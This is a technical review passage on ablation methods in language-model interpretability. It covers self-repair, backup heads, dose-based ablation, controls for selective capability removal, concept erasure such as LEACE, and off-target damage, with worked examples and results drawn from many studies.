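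In other cases the replacement methods agree on the main result. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranks 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small by their effect on factual recall. The first layer's MLP has the largest effect under zero ablation, mean ablation and swaps between prompts, although the sizes of the effects differ. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats its main comparison with three replacements because both zeros and means can push activations outside their normal range. The choice matters far more when an experimenter keeps a few components and replaces everything else. In one such test in *Through the Looking Glass*, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values.

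### Direct and total effect

Even a well-chosen replacement leaves a second problem: later components respond to the altered residual stream, and their response can hide the loss. To separate the two, researchers look at a token's logit, which is its score before the conversion into probabilities. They compare two changes in that score:

direct effect = change in the logit when the component is replaced and everything after it stays at its normal value

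total effect = change in the logit when the component is replaced and everything after it responds

self-repair = total effect − direct effect

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which is the direct effect plus any self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token. Replacing its output with something irrelevant has a direct effect of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the total effect is −0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

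One might expect the total effect to be the larger of the two, since removing a component should also disrupt later components that use its output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite for most prompts and layers in a 7-billion-weight version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. They use two toy networks to show how this can happen. In both, one component passes on the value 1 and a later component adds something to it:

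| | Intact output | Output after zeroing the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure: the later component subtracts whatever the first one added | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Self-repair: the later component adds 1 only if the first one fails | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

In both networks, the direct effect is −1 and the total effect is 0. In the erasure network, the first component makes no difference to the output. In the self-repair network, it supplies the whole answer until it is ablated. A small drop after an ablation can occur in either case, so it does not prove that a component is unimportant.

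In the IOI task, for example, three heads in GPT-2 small, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the model's margin, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Removing all three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight later heads, which earlier researchers had labelled backup name movers, rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals added together.

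### How large self-repair is

On 1,209 factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with values from 15 other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the model's top answer. They called this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated even though Google DeepMind had trained it without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected of teaching networks to do so.

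Removing a whole layer is a large intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, so Rushing and Nanda resampled single heads on general text from the web and other sources, in models of several families and sizes. Many heads in later layers still showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the head's lost contribution, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, the size of that effect hardly predicted the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clean explanation.

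One cause is a rescaling step. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Removing a head that agrees with other components makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda give the change in the logit as

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

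where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose the original logit is 10, the direct effect is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. A 2% difference in scale has offset nearly two-fifths of the loss, although no later component has done anything new. Averaged over many heads, this step made up for roughly 30% of the direct effect, a figure that Rushing and Nanda treat as a rough indication. Zero ablation can distort the scale especially strongly. They advise avoiding it or holding the divisor fixed.

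A second cause is erasure, in which individual MLP neurons partly cancel an earlier component's effect. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first component also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and the formula above gives 0.7 of self-repair. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has about 11,000 neurons, and the single most active such neuron offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, though different neurons did this on different prompts.

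Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was a purposeful mechanism in the models. They came to doubt this because the repair caused by rescaling is only a side effect of arithmetic. They also consider a more general hypothesis, that the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer reduces the remaining error. If an early head failed to do a task, a later head with the same ability would then do it instead. However, some basic heads seem to have no replacement, which counts against this hypothesis.

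In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed the ten strongest name-retrieving heads from GPT-2 XL and measured what contributed to the repair on IOI prompts. The rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression by copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. Other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51, and the final rescaling supplied 0.14.

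They then removed contributions worth 0.5 logits from models in the Pythia family, all trained on the same data. The model with 410 million weights restored slightly more than it had lost. In the model with 12 billion weights, a drop of 0.38 logits remained. At least on this task, a small drop is therefore weaker evidence that a component is unimportant in the small model than in the large one. The large model still compensated somewhat, as a separate test showed: holding its backup heads at their normal outputs increased the drop from 0.58 to 0.88 logits.

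These backups are easy to miss in an intact model, where removing one may change nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on single components of the intact model can be identical for a dormant backup and an irrelevant component. Their method removes the main heads first, and then ranks each other head by how much its own ablation effect has grown:

growth = effect of removing the head when the main heads are already gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

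In GPT-2 small, a method that ranks heads after first removing a set of other heads placed a documented backup head above a randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing a different set of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to 40%, which is below chance. The method finds backups for the particular heads removed, so an experimenter has to know beforehand which heads to remove.

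### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that much apparent repair comes from opposition already present in the intact model. An ablation weakens the signal that the opposing component responds to, so the opposition weakens too. This differs from what the term "backup" suggests, which is a component that starts working when another fails.

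To test this they needed to vary a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They paired each prompt with a partner that differs only in the property of interest. If v is the replacement value, its dose is

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the average of the component's activations on the two prompts, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current prompt. A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 gives the component its value on the partner.

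In the earlier example, a plural sentence has an activation of 5 and its singular partner 3, so m is 4 and Δ is −2. Mean ablation inserts 4, a dose of 0. Resampling inserts 5 or 3, a dose of +1 or −1. Zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × (4 − 0) / (−2) = −4, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong. For the singular sentence Δ is +2, so zeroing the same head gives a dose of +4, which has the opposite effect and strengthens the correct signal fourfold.

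Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights to judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner with only the claimed fact changed. In every model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carried 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. They set the core to different doses and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the right verdict. Between doses of −1 and +1, most of them roughly followed a straight line:

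contribution = own + γ × dose

The component's contribution is own + γ × dose, where own is the part that does not depend on the core and γ is the strength of the response to the core. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the contribution is −2 in the intact model, where the dose is +1, so the component works against the right verdict. At dose 0 the contribution is +1. In an ablation study, this gain of 3 would count as repair, although the component follows the same rule at both doses.

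The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, and positive for 16, which they call relays. They had chosen directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio is weak evidence about the rest of the network. They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then checked them at +½ and −½, where the typical error was 9% of a direction's range. A component that switched on only when the signal fell below some level should have produced a bend. A later direction's slope also tended to be larger when the core's output more closely matched the weights through which that direction reads the stream, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. This supports the view that the response is part of the trained network, though the match predicted the directions' ordinary contributions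 about as well.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on IOI in GPT-2 small, with two of the name movers as the core. Ten of the heads that earlier researchers had assigned to the task were in later layers, where the core could affect them. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes, and five of the seven had been labelled backup name movers. A copy-suppression head had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. An eighth head had a curved response, which became nearly straight when they also controlled the copy-suppression head it depends on.

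### Rereading the earlier results

For erasure, the dose account implies that the direct effect is the misleading number, rather than the ablation result. If one component adds 1 and another always subtracts 0.7 in response, the output depends on the first component for only 0.3. Ablation measures this correctly, while the direct effect of 1 exaggerates the component's importance. The late MLPs in McGrath and colleagues' study and the neurons in Rushing and Nanda's resemble the second component, since they were already lowering the answer's score before the ablation.

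Uneven doses may also explain some of the noise. Mean ablation of the two name movers gave a typical dose close to 0, but 40% of prompt pairs for one name mover and 8% for the other received a dose beyond −1 or +1, where the straight-line relationship no longer holds. In the true-or-false task, where some pairs differed very little, the dose from mean ablation reached 5.1. Resampling adds more variation, because each replacement may come from a prompt with the same property or the opposite one. However, Ahmad and colleagues did not recalculate Rushing and Nanda's results, and ordinary text has no natural partner prompts from which to compute a dose.

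The evidence that backups only stop opposing the right answer is weaker. A negative slope means that a component contributes more as the core's signal falls, but the component need not lower the right answer's score in the intact model. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the backup name movers raised the right name's margin by 0.57 in the intact model and by 1.68 after the name movers were removed. That fits a straight line with a negative slope, but it also fits the ordinary meaning of "backup". Gupta and colleagues' figures are also inconclusive. Copy suppression accounted for only a third of the repair in GPT-2 XL, but some of the other heads and MLPs that contributed may also have been opposing the answer.

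Removing both components can distinguish erasure from true backup. In the erasure example, removing the component that adds 1 lowers the logit by 0.3, and also removing the one that subtracts 0.7 makes no further difference. With a true backup, the first removal has little effect and the second causes the failure. Gong and colleagues' joint removal on IOI, with its 1.9-fold damage, looks like true backup. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that their experiments do not rule out components that don't respond to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. Finding such a component would refute their account in that setting.

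## Removing one capability while sparing the others

Self-repair can hide a loss that an explanation predicts. A large loss can also mislead, because removing enough of a network makes it worse at almost everything. A removal supports an explanation only if it harms the ability being explained, spares others, and does so more clearly than a comparable removal elsewhere. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a result. Removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model, lowered its score by 41% on school maths problems and 60% on arithmetic, but by only 1% on general tasks. Removing five random heads lowered the maths score by 6% and left the arithmetic score about the same.

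### The order of the steps

A selective removal has six steps:

1. State the hypothesis and the results it predicts, including how large a loss would count as support.
2. Locate the part on one set of examples.
3. Remove it.
4. Confirm that the removal took out the intended part.
5. Measure the target ability on new examples.
6. Measure a set of abilities that should survive.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for setting numerical pass marks before the analysis, because researchers then cannot quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. Step 5 uses new examples because the parts with the largest effects in one sample rank there partly by chance.

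Errors in the removal code can also undermine an ablation. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found such an error in existing code for removing heads from GPT-2 small. A transformer multiplies the outputs of a layer's heads by a shared matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. The code zeroed a head-sized slice of that result, in which each number could already contain contributions from every head. Huang compared it with a correct version on a copying task, in which the model sees four random words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. The effects of removing each of the 144 heads were almost uncorrelated between the two versions (a correlation of 0.06), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

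For the later steps, Huang measured the log-probability of the right answer, which can change even when the model's first choice does not. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the sums that Huang used as a comparison, so its accuracy on sums could not fall. Huang removed the heads one at a time. On new examples, removing one of the top five lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for heads in random sets of five.

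It was less clear whether the heads were specific to copying. On average, removing one of them harmed copying more than sums, but about 8% of random sets showed at least as large a difference, and in a larger rerun 27% did. In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the chosen heads showed a larger difference than every random set. Sums are also a weak test of whether a removal spares other capabilities, because even the intact GPT-2 small cannot do them.

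### Random parts of the same number and size

The simplest rival explanation is that removing any five heads would have done as much damage. To test this, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model and averaged the single-head effects within each set. But four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers, where damage may affect every later layer. Huang therefore drew another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen set. The average effect per head in these sets was 0.05, and no set had an average as large as that of the chosen heads.

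The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If removing the chosen part does more damage than removing any of B random sets, the p-value (the chance of so extreme a result if the part were no different from a random one) is 1/(B + 1). With five random sets, it cannot be lower than 1/6. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compared the neurons for each of 16 concepts with 320 random sets. This allows a minimum p-value of 1/321, just below the 0.05/16, or 1/320, that a standard correction for 16 tests requires of the smallest p-value. At the end of training, removing eight of the 16 groups of neurons did more damage than removing any random set. A few random sets did far more damage than the rest because they included neurons the model depends on heavily, so a small sample can misrepresent the effect of random removal.

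A control that removes the same number of components as the target can also remove more important ones. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) studied a Qwen model with two kinds of layer. Removing its six standard attention layers raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to 625. Removing six random layers raised it to 41,154 on average, so almost any target would look harmless compared with this control.

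### Damage matched on overall performance

Suppose removing part of a model halves its ability to write code, while removing a random part of the same size, as a control, has no effect. The removed part may still matter for language in general rather than for code in particular, and code may suffer first because one wrong symbol can break a program. To rule this out, the experimenter enlarges or changes the control until it harms overall performance as much as the targeted removal does, then compares how much each removal harms coding.

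*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends such a control for its own findings. Removing a core set of weights made the models' activations less predictive of human brain activity, but it also raised perplexity enormously.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to comparing ablations that do equal damage. When a steering vector (a direction added to the model's activations) disrupts an answer, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes corrects itself before finishing. Removing 26 features associated with self-correction made this much rarer. The control removed three random sets of 26 features, matched to the original set on how often and how strongly they are active. This had a similar effect on the quality of the model's first attempts but did not reduce self-correction, so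 general damage is an unlikely explanation.

### Increasing doses

An experimenter who reports only one size of removal may have picked the size at which the target and the control differ most. Removing more and more parts, and reporting each result, guards against this and shows whether the capability declines steadily or is lost only when the whole model breaks down. The dose here is the number of parts removed, whereas in Ahmad and colleagues' work it is the strength of a signal.

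Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models short logic problems with the answer "True" or "False". They identified heads that attend back to the truth values stated in the problem, and replaced the outputs of these "fact-retrieval" heads with averages. The table gives the change in the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, for Qwen3-14B when the facts come first in the prompt:

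| Heads removed | Fact-retrieval heads | Random heads with no identified role |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| 16 | −0.37 | +0.03 |
| 32 | −0.58 | +0.05 |
| 64 | −0.74 | +0.04 |

The loss grew as more heads were removed, while the control stayed near zero. The test was less informative in two other models. In Mistral-7B, removing random heads also did serious damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing eight heads lowered accuracy from 60% to 55%, and removing 64 lowered it no further.

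### Double dissociation

A task can also fail first because it is harder. Neuropsychologists deal with this by looking for a double dissociation, in which removing part A harms only task A and removing part B harms only task B. If task A were merely more fragile, both removals should harm it. The best-known human example comes from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) describes people with Broca's aphasia as speaking with effort and losing grammar but understanding relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia, by contrast, speak fluently but make little sense.

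*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares the effects of removing heads that respond to the content of a problem, heads that respond to its abstract form, and random heads, at every ablation dose up to half of the model's heads.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, came close to a double dissociation in Gemma 2 2B. Given a prompt about the capital of China, the intact model gives "Beijing" a probability of 97%. After they removed a group of features for China, the likeliest answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, all capitals of other countries. After they removed a group for capital cities, the likeliest answers included "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai", so this removal spared the country but mostly erased the request for its capital.

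However, Deng and colleagues had chosen these groups partly by checking which removals changed the answers in this way, so the example illustrates the pattern but is a weak test of it. In a fairer test with differently worded questions about countries, they removed one country's features and amplified another's, and the model gave the second country's answer 96% of the time. Removing the features for country facts left accuracy on verb tasks at 100%, but removing the features for verb tasks lowered accuracy on country facts to 73%.

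Removing overlapping sets of components can produce different symptoms. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of heads whose removal makes a model's output resemble one of two kinds of aphasia. Two sets of m and n heads chosen at random from a model's N heads would share mn/N heads on average. Over 13 pairs of sets, the total expected by chance was 165 shared heads, and the actual total was 517. A double dissociation is therefore evidence that two abilities rely on partly different components, but they may still share many components.

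### Removing a direction

An explanation may name a direction in the residual stream instead of a head or a neuron. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction and h is an activation, projection removes the part of h that lies along u:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

The dot product h·u measures how far h extends along u. Subtracting (h·u)u from h changes this amount to h·u − (h·u)(u·u), which is zero because u·u = 1. The part of h at right angles to u stays the same, so projection is zero ablation of a single direction. Replacing h·u with its average instead of zero gives the corresponding mean ablation.

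Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, applied projection to Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. They took 25 cases in which the model accepted a falsehood in the prompt, although the true answer could still be read from its intermediate layers. In a band of layers, they then removed the direction that promotes the false word, and the model gave the true answer in 11 of the 25 cases. Removing a random direction, the direction for an unrelated word or the direction for the true word did not restore the true answer in any case.

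When the direction promoting a word was removed, the true answer often took that word's place. This is more informative than the drop in the word's frequency, which was expected. Davide and Collovà also trained a probe that read truth from the activations with 77% accuracy. Removing the probe's direction restored no answers, which again shows that information can be readable from the activations without controlling the output.

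### Erasing a concept

A concept with many values, such as part of speech, usually occupies more than one direction. Amnesic probing therefore projects out all the directions found by repeated probing, and compares this with removing the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues added a second control to test whether the erased directions also carried information unrelated to the concept. They gave BERT's word-prediction layer the correct labels as an extra input and retrained that layer. If only the labels were missing, its performance should recover.

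Erasing broad part-of-speech categories lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while erasing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Returning the part-of-speech labels raised accuracy to 97.3%, slightly above the original figure because the labels help even an intact model. Erasing and then returning grammatical dependency labels brought accuracy back only to 73.8%, so that erasure had evidently destroyed other information too.

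Repeated probing is a blunt method because it removes so many directions. In the rerun reported in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, the random control did more damage than the real erasure for two of three properties, so those two comparisons gave no evidence that BERT used the properties. The rerun then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, running from the average activation of all the other classes to the average of that class. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses the averages in a way that also accounts for correlations between the entries of the activation. For dependency labels, with 94.1% accuracy before any erasure, the results were:

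| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probing | 779, some redundant | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

The results still support the conclusion that BERT uses dependency labels, but erasing them with the two precise methods lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points, rather than the original 87. Putting the labels back raised accuracy to about 97% after either precise method, compared with 87% after repeated probing.

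Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the method from a theorem about linear probes. Such a probe multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its average score for a class equals its score for the average activation of that class. Under the usual measures of error, which are convex, spreading the scores around that average cannot reduce the average error. If all the classes have the same average activation, the probe therefore does no better than one that ignores the activation. The converse also holds. To hide a concept from linear probes, it is necessary and sufficient to make the class averages equal, and LEACE does this with the smallest average squared change to the activations:

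r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally and independently in every direction, P keeps only the directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

A made-up activation with two entries shows how this differs from simple projection. Let s be +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, with both equally common. Let n depend on something unrelated, such as sentence length, and have an average of zero. The first entry of the activation is s + n and the second is n. The average activation is (1, 0) for plural subjects and (−1, 0) for singular ones, so the two averages differ along u = (1, 0).

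| | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Original | s + n | n |
| Projection along u | 0 | n |
| LEACE | n | n |

Projection and LEACE both make the class averages equal, but projection also deletes n from the first entry, where a later layer may use it. LEACE subtracts the second entry from the first to get s, and removes only s. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods are equivalent when the activations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction.

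LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase part of speech from BERT. Twenty rounds of repeated probing removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information readable. The erasure had its largest effect in layer 11 with LEACE and in layer 6 with repeated probing. Elazar and colleagues had also used repeated probing but found the largest effect in layer 11 after subtracting the damage done by removing random directions, which suggests that a good control can partly make up for a crude removal.

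Later layers can also recover an erased concept. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Belrose and colleagues therefore erased part of speech from every layer in turn, fitting each erasure to activations that the earlier ones had already changed. In LLaMA-7B, this raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that also hides a concept from linear probes raised the error to 3.24, so most of that method's effect probably came from damage to information other than part of speech.

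In Pythia-6.9B, LEACE raised the error from 0.64 to 3.57. A model that ignored the context and predicted tokens only by their frequency would have an error of 2.66. Missing information alone cannot explain an error higher than that, so the erasure must also have given the later layers misleading input, which Li and Janson would call spoofing.

The guarantee has limits even for linear scores. Suppose singular subjects always score 0, while plural subjects score +1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but plural subjects usually score higher. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages do not prevent this kind of ranking, and a later MLP could use the difference. Erasure can also remove useful information correlated with the concept. A newer method, SPLINCE, hides the concept from linear probes while preserving the activation's covariance with the task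 label.

### Testing for features that detect bad grammar

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, made their hypothesis pass several tests at once. The hypothesis was that language models have features that respond to broken grammatical rules and make the offending sentence less likely. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, one grammatical and one not, covering 13 grammatical phenomena. In each of six models, they selected sparse-autoencoder features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences, removed them, and compared the result with removing the same number of random features. They counted a phenomenon as confirmed only if all three criteria held in the same layer:

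- The ungrammatical sentences became more likely, and by more than under the control.
- The log-likelihood of the grammatical sentences changed by less than 0.05 on average, with no significant difference from the control.
- The ungrammatical sentences ended up more likely than the grammatical ones on average, by a larger margin than under the control.

One of the 13 phenomena passed all three criteria with statistical significance in GPT-2, and none did in the other five models. Between 6 and 13 phenomena passed the first criterion, depending on the model. Researchers using only that criterion could have reported violation detectors in every model.

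Subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 shows why the other criteria are useful. Removing the features raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, while the control lowered it by 0.02. But removing the features also raised the log-likelihood of grammatical sentences by 0.23. The features therefore seem to affect how likely sentences are in general, rather than whether the model penalises an error.

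Even the one success is doubtful, because a breakdown of the GPT-2 results that chooses layers by a different rule shows no phenomenon passing all three criteria. But the criteria may be too strict. For irregular word forms, the removal changed the log-likelihood of grammatical sentences by 0.016, and it failed because this differed significantly from the control's change of 0.029, even though it was smaller. The third criterion is also stricter than it needs to be. It is meant to show that the removal affects ungrammatical sentences more, but it requires them to end up more likely than the grammatical ones, which depends partly on the gap before the removal. Hardy and Padó add that the autoencoders may have missed the relevant features, or that a detector may be spread over several layers. The study is therefore good evidence that the particular features it selected are not violation detectors,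 but weaker evidence that the models have none.

### Removing the weights for writing code

Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, removed individual weights instead of features. They estimated how much each weight matters for predicting code and for predicting Wikipedia articles by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the loss. Their "capability region" contains the weights in the top 0.5% for code but not for Wikipedia. As a control, they removed the same number of other weights from each matrix, with a similar distribution of sizes. The table shows percentage scores for code (Python problems solved in HumanEval), maths (GSM8K) and everyday reasoning (HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test).

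| Model | Test | Intact | Region removed | Control removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code | 62.8 | 0.0 | 59.8 |
| | Maths | 81.5 | 18.0 | 74.5 |
| | Everyday reasoning | 78.6 | 68.4 | 77.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Code | 38.4 | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| | Maths | 54.0 | 32.0 | 39.0 |
| | Everyday reasoning | 82.4 | 80.8 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Code | 48.8 | 0.0 | 47.0 |
| | Maths | 68.5 | 55.5 | 63.5 |
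| | Everyday reasoning | 69.2 | 67.4 | 66.6 |

The contrast with the control is large. Kum and colleagues left Python out of the code they used to find the region, so the weights are not specific to one programming language. But Llama-3.1-8B also lost substantial maths ability, and they call the region "code-biased rather than code-exclusive". Everyday reasoning may have held up partly because its test only required choosing between given answers, which is easier than writing the long, exact answers that code and maths require.

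The control matches the removed region in the number and size of its weights, but not in overall damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the region raised perplexity from 8.3 to 15.3, while the control raised it only to 9.4. The smaller doses provide a partial check on whether this damage explains the loss of coding ability. With a threshold of 0.1% instead of 0.5%, perplexity was already 15.5, but the model still solved 28.7% of the code problems. General damage, at least as measured by perplexity, therefore cannot explain the further fall to zero at 0.5%. The maths score also fell between the two thresholds, from 40.5% to 18.0%, so the additional weights were not specific to code.

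Kum and colleagues then compressed or adapted each model in seven ways and removed the original region from the resulting 21 versions. Code scores fell to zero or close to it, while the controls left each version with at least 61% of its score. When they searched the changed models for the region again, they typically recovered only about 60% of the original weights, yet removing the new region also stopped nearly all of the models from writing working code. A set of weights whose removal abolishes an ability may therefore not be the only such set.

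## When a removal damages other abilities

Kum and colleagues set out to remove Llama-3.1-8B's ability to write code, and the model also lost most of its ability to do school maths. A change in an ability that the removal was meant to spare is called an off-target effect. It may occur because the two abilities use the same weights or heads, or occupy overlapping directions. The removal may also have damaged the whole network, with the target ability failing first. Or the altered activations may have triggered a computation that the intact model never performs, in which case we can learn little from the result about how the model normally works.

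### Shared components

One way to estimate how far two abilities can be separated is to let an optimiser search for the most selective removal. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, did this for 24 abilities in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model. They left each weight matrix W in place and trained a small correction to its output:

output = Wx + (α/r)BAx

Here A reduces the input x to r numbers, B expands them to the size of the output, and α sets the strength. Fu and colleagues used r = 2, so each correction could respond to only two directions of its input. Training lowered the probability of right answers relative to wrong ones, with a penalty for any correction that was active on ordinary text. The intact model had a perplexity of 11.12 and an average score of 0.497 over all 24 abilities. Seven of the removals gave these results:

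| Ability removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity after | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100% | 0% | 11.11 | 0.516 |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4% | 19.4% | 11.21 | 0.480 |
| Logical reasoning | 93.9% | 51.5% | 11.29 | 0.460 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 94.9% | 56.4% | 12.42 | 0.379 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1% | 24.1% | 17.18 | 0.426 |
| Memory and context | 75.0% | 41.7% | 18.01 | 0.422 |
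| Language generation | 100% | 77.8% | 50.60 | 0.415 |

Removing language generation badly damaged other abilities. Fu and colleagues attribute this to language generation's reliance on "broad, shared circuitry". This is plausible, since the damage occurred even though the training penalised changes to ordinary text.

Perplexity does not measure all of the damage. Removing common-sense reasoning raised perplexity only slightly, but it lowered the average score more than removing language generation did. Common sense is one of the 24 abilities in the average, so losing it completely could lower the average by at most 1/24, or 0.042. The average fell by 0.118, so most of the loss came from other abilities.

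An edit that seems to remove one ability and leave the others almost intact may have done something else. Fu and colleagues count an answer as right if the model gives it a higher probability than one wrong alternative, so a model that had lost its ability to do maths would score about 50%. A score of 0% suggests that the training made the model favour wrong answers, not that it removed the ability to calculate. For moal reasoning, four of the five sample questions they print have the answer "yes", so a new bias towards "no" could account for much of the fall. The edits show that a small change can spoil one kind of answer and leave ordinary text almost unaffected, but they don't show that the intact model keeps the ability in those directions, which Fu and colleagues say may be neither unique nor minimal.

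The ablation method itself can also cause damage to other abilities. On IOI, the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", Fu and colleagues used causal tracing to pick ten components and corrupted them with noise, which lowered accuracy by 38 points and raised perplexity to 104. Their own method lowered accuracy by 43 points with a perplexity of 11.2, so the damage from the noise is not evidence that IOI cannot be separated from other abilities.

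### Overlapping directions

Suppose a model stores two properties along directions u and v, each of length 1, and their cosine (the dot product u·v) is 0.6. Projecting out u also removes the part of v that lies along u:

v′ = v − (v·u)u = v − 0.6u

Removing a direction u also weakens the signal along any direction v that overlaps with it. If u and v are unit vectors with cosine c, a later layer that reads along v receives 1 − c² of the original signal. For example, if u is (1, 0) and v is (0.6, 0.8), their cosine is 0.6. Projecting out u turns v into v′ = (0, 0.8), and v·v′ = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so 64% of the signal remains. The layer would receive 96% at a cosine of 0.2 and 19% at a cosine of 0.9.

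The trade-off remains even if the experimenter chooses the direction more carefully. Removing only the part of u at right angles to v would spare v completely but leave 36% of u's signal in place. How much the overlap matters also depends on the later layers. A layer that reads along (0, 1) loses nothing, because it receives 0.8 from v both before and after u is projected out.

Removing a direction u can damage an ability that relies on another direction v if the two overlap. Random directions are a weak control for this problem because they barely overlap with v. In GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so projecting out one removes about 0.1% of the signal along the other. A better control direction would overlap with v as much as u does.

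Related concepts can overlap far more. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* derives steering vectors for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia by subtracting a model's average activations on healthy speakers' transcripts from its averages on patients' transcripts. The median cosine between the two vectors was between 0.79 and 0.90 in every model and task, so projecting out one would leave roughly 19–38% of the other's signal. Much of the overlap comes from features common to all aphasic speech. Projecting out this common direction left remainders that pointed partly in opposite directions. Adding only the Wernicke remainder led a classifier to label the output as Wernicke's aphasia in all 22 combinations of model and task, compared with 12 for the full vector.

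### General damage that looks like a specific loss

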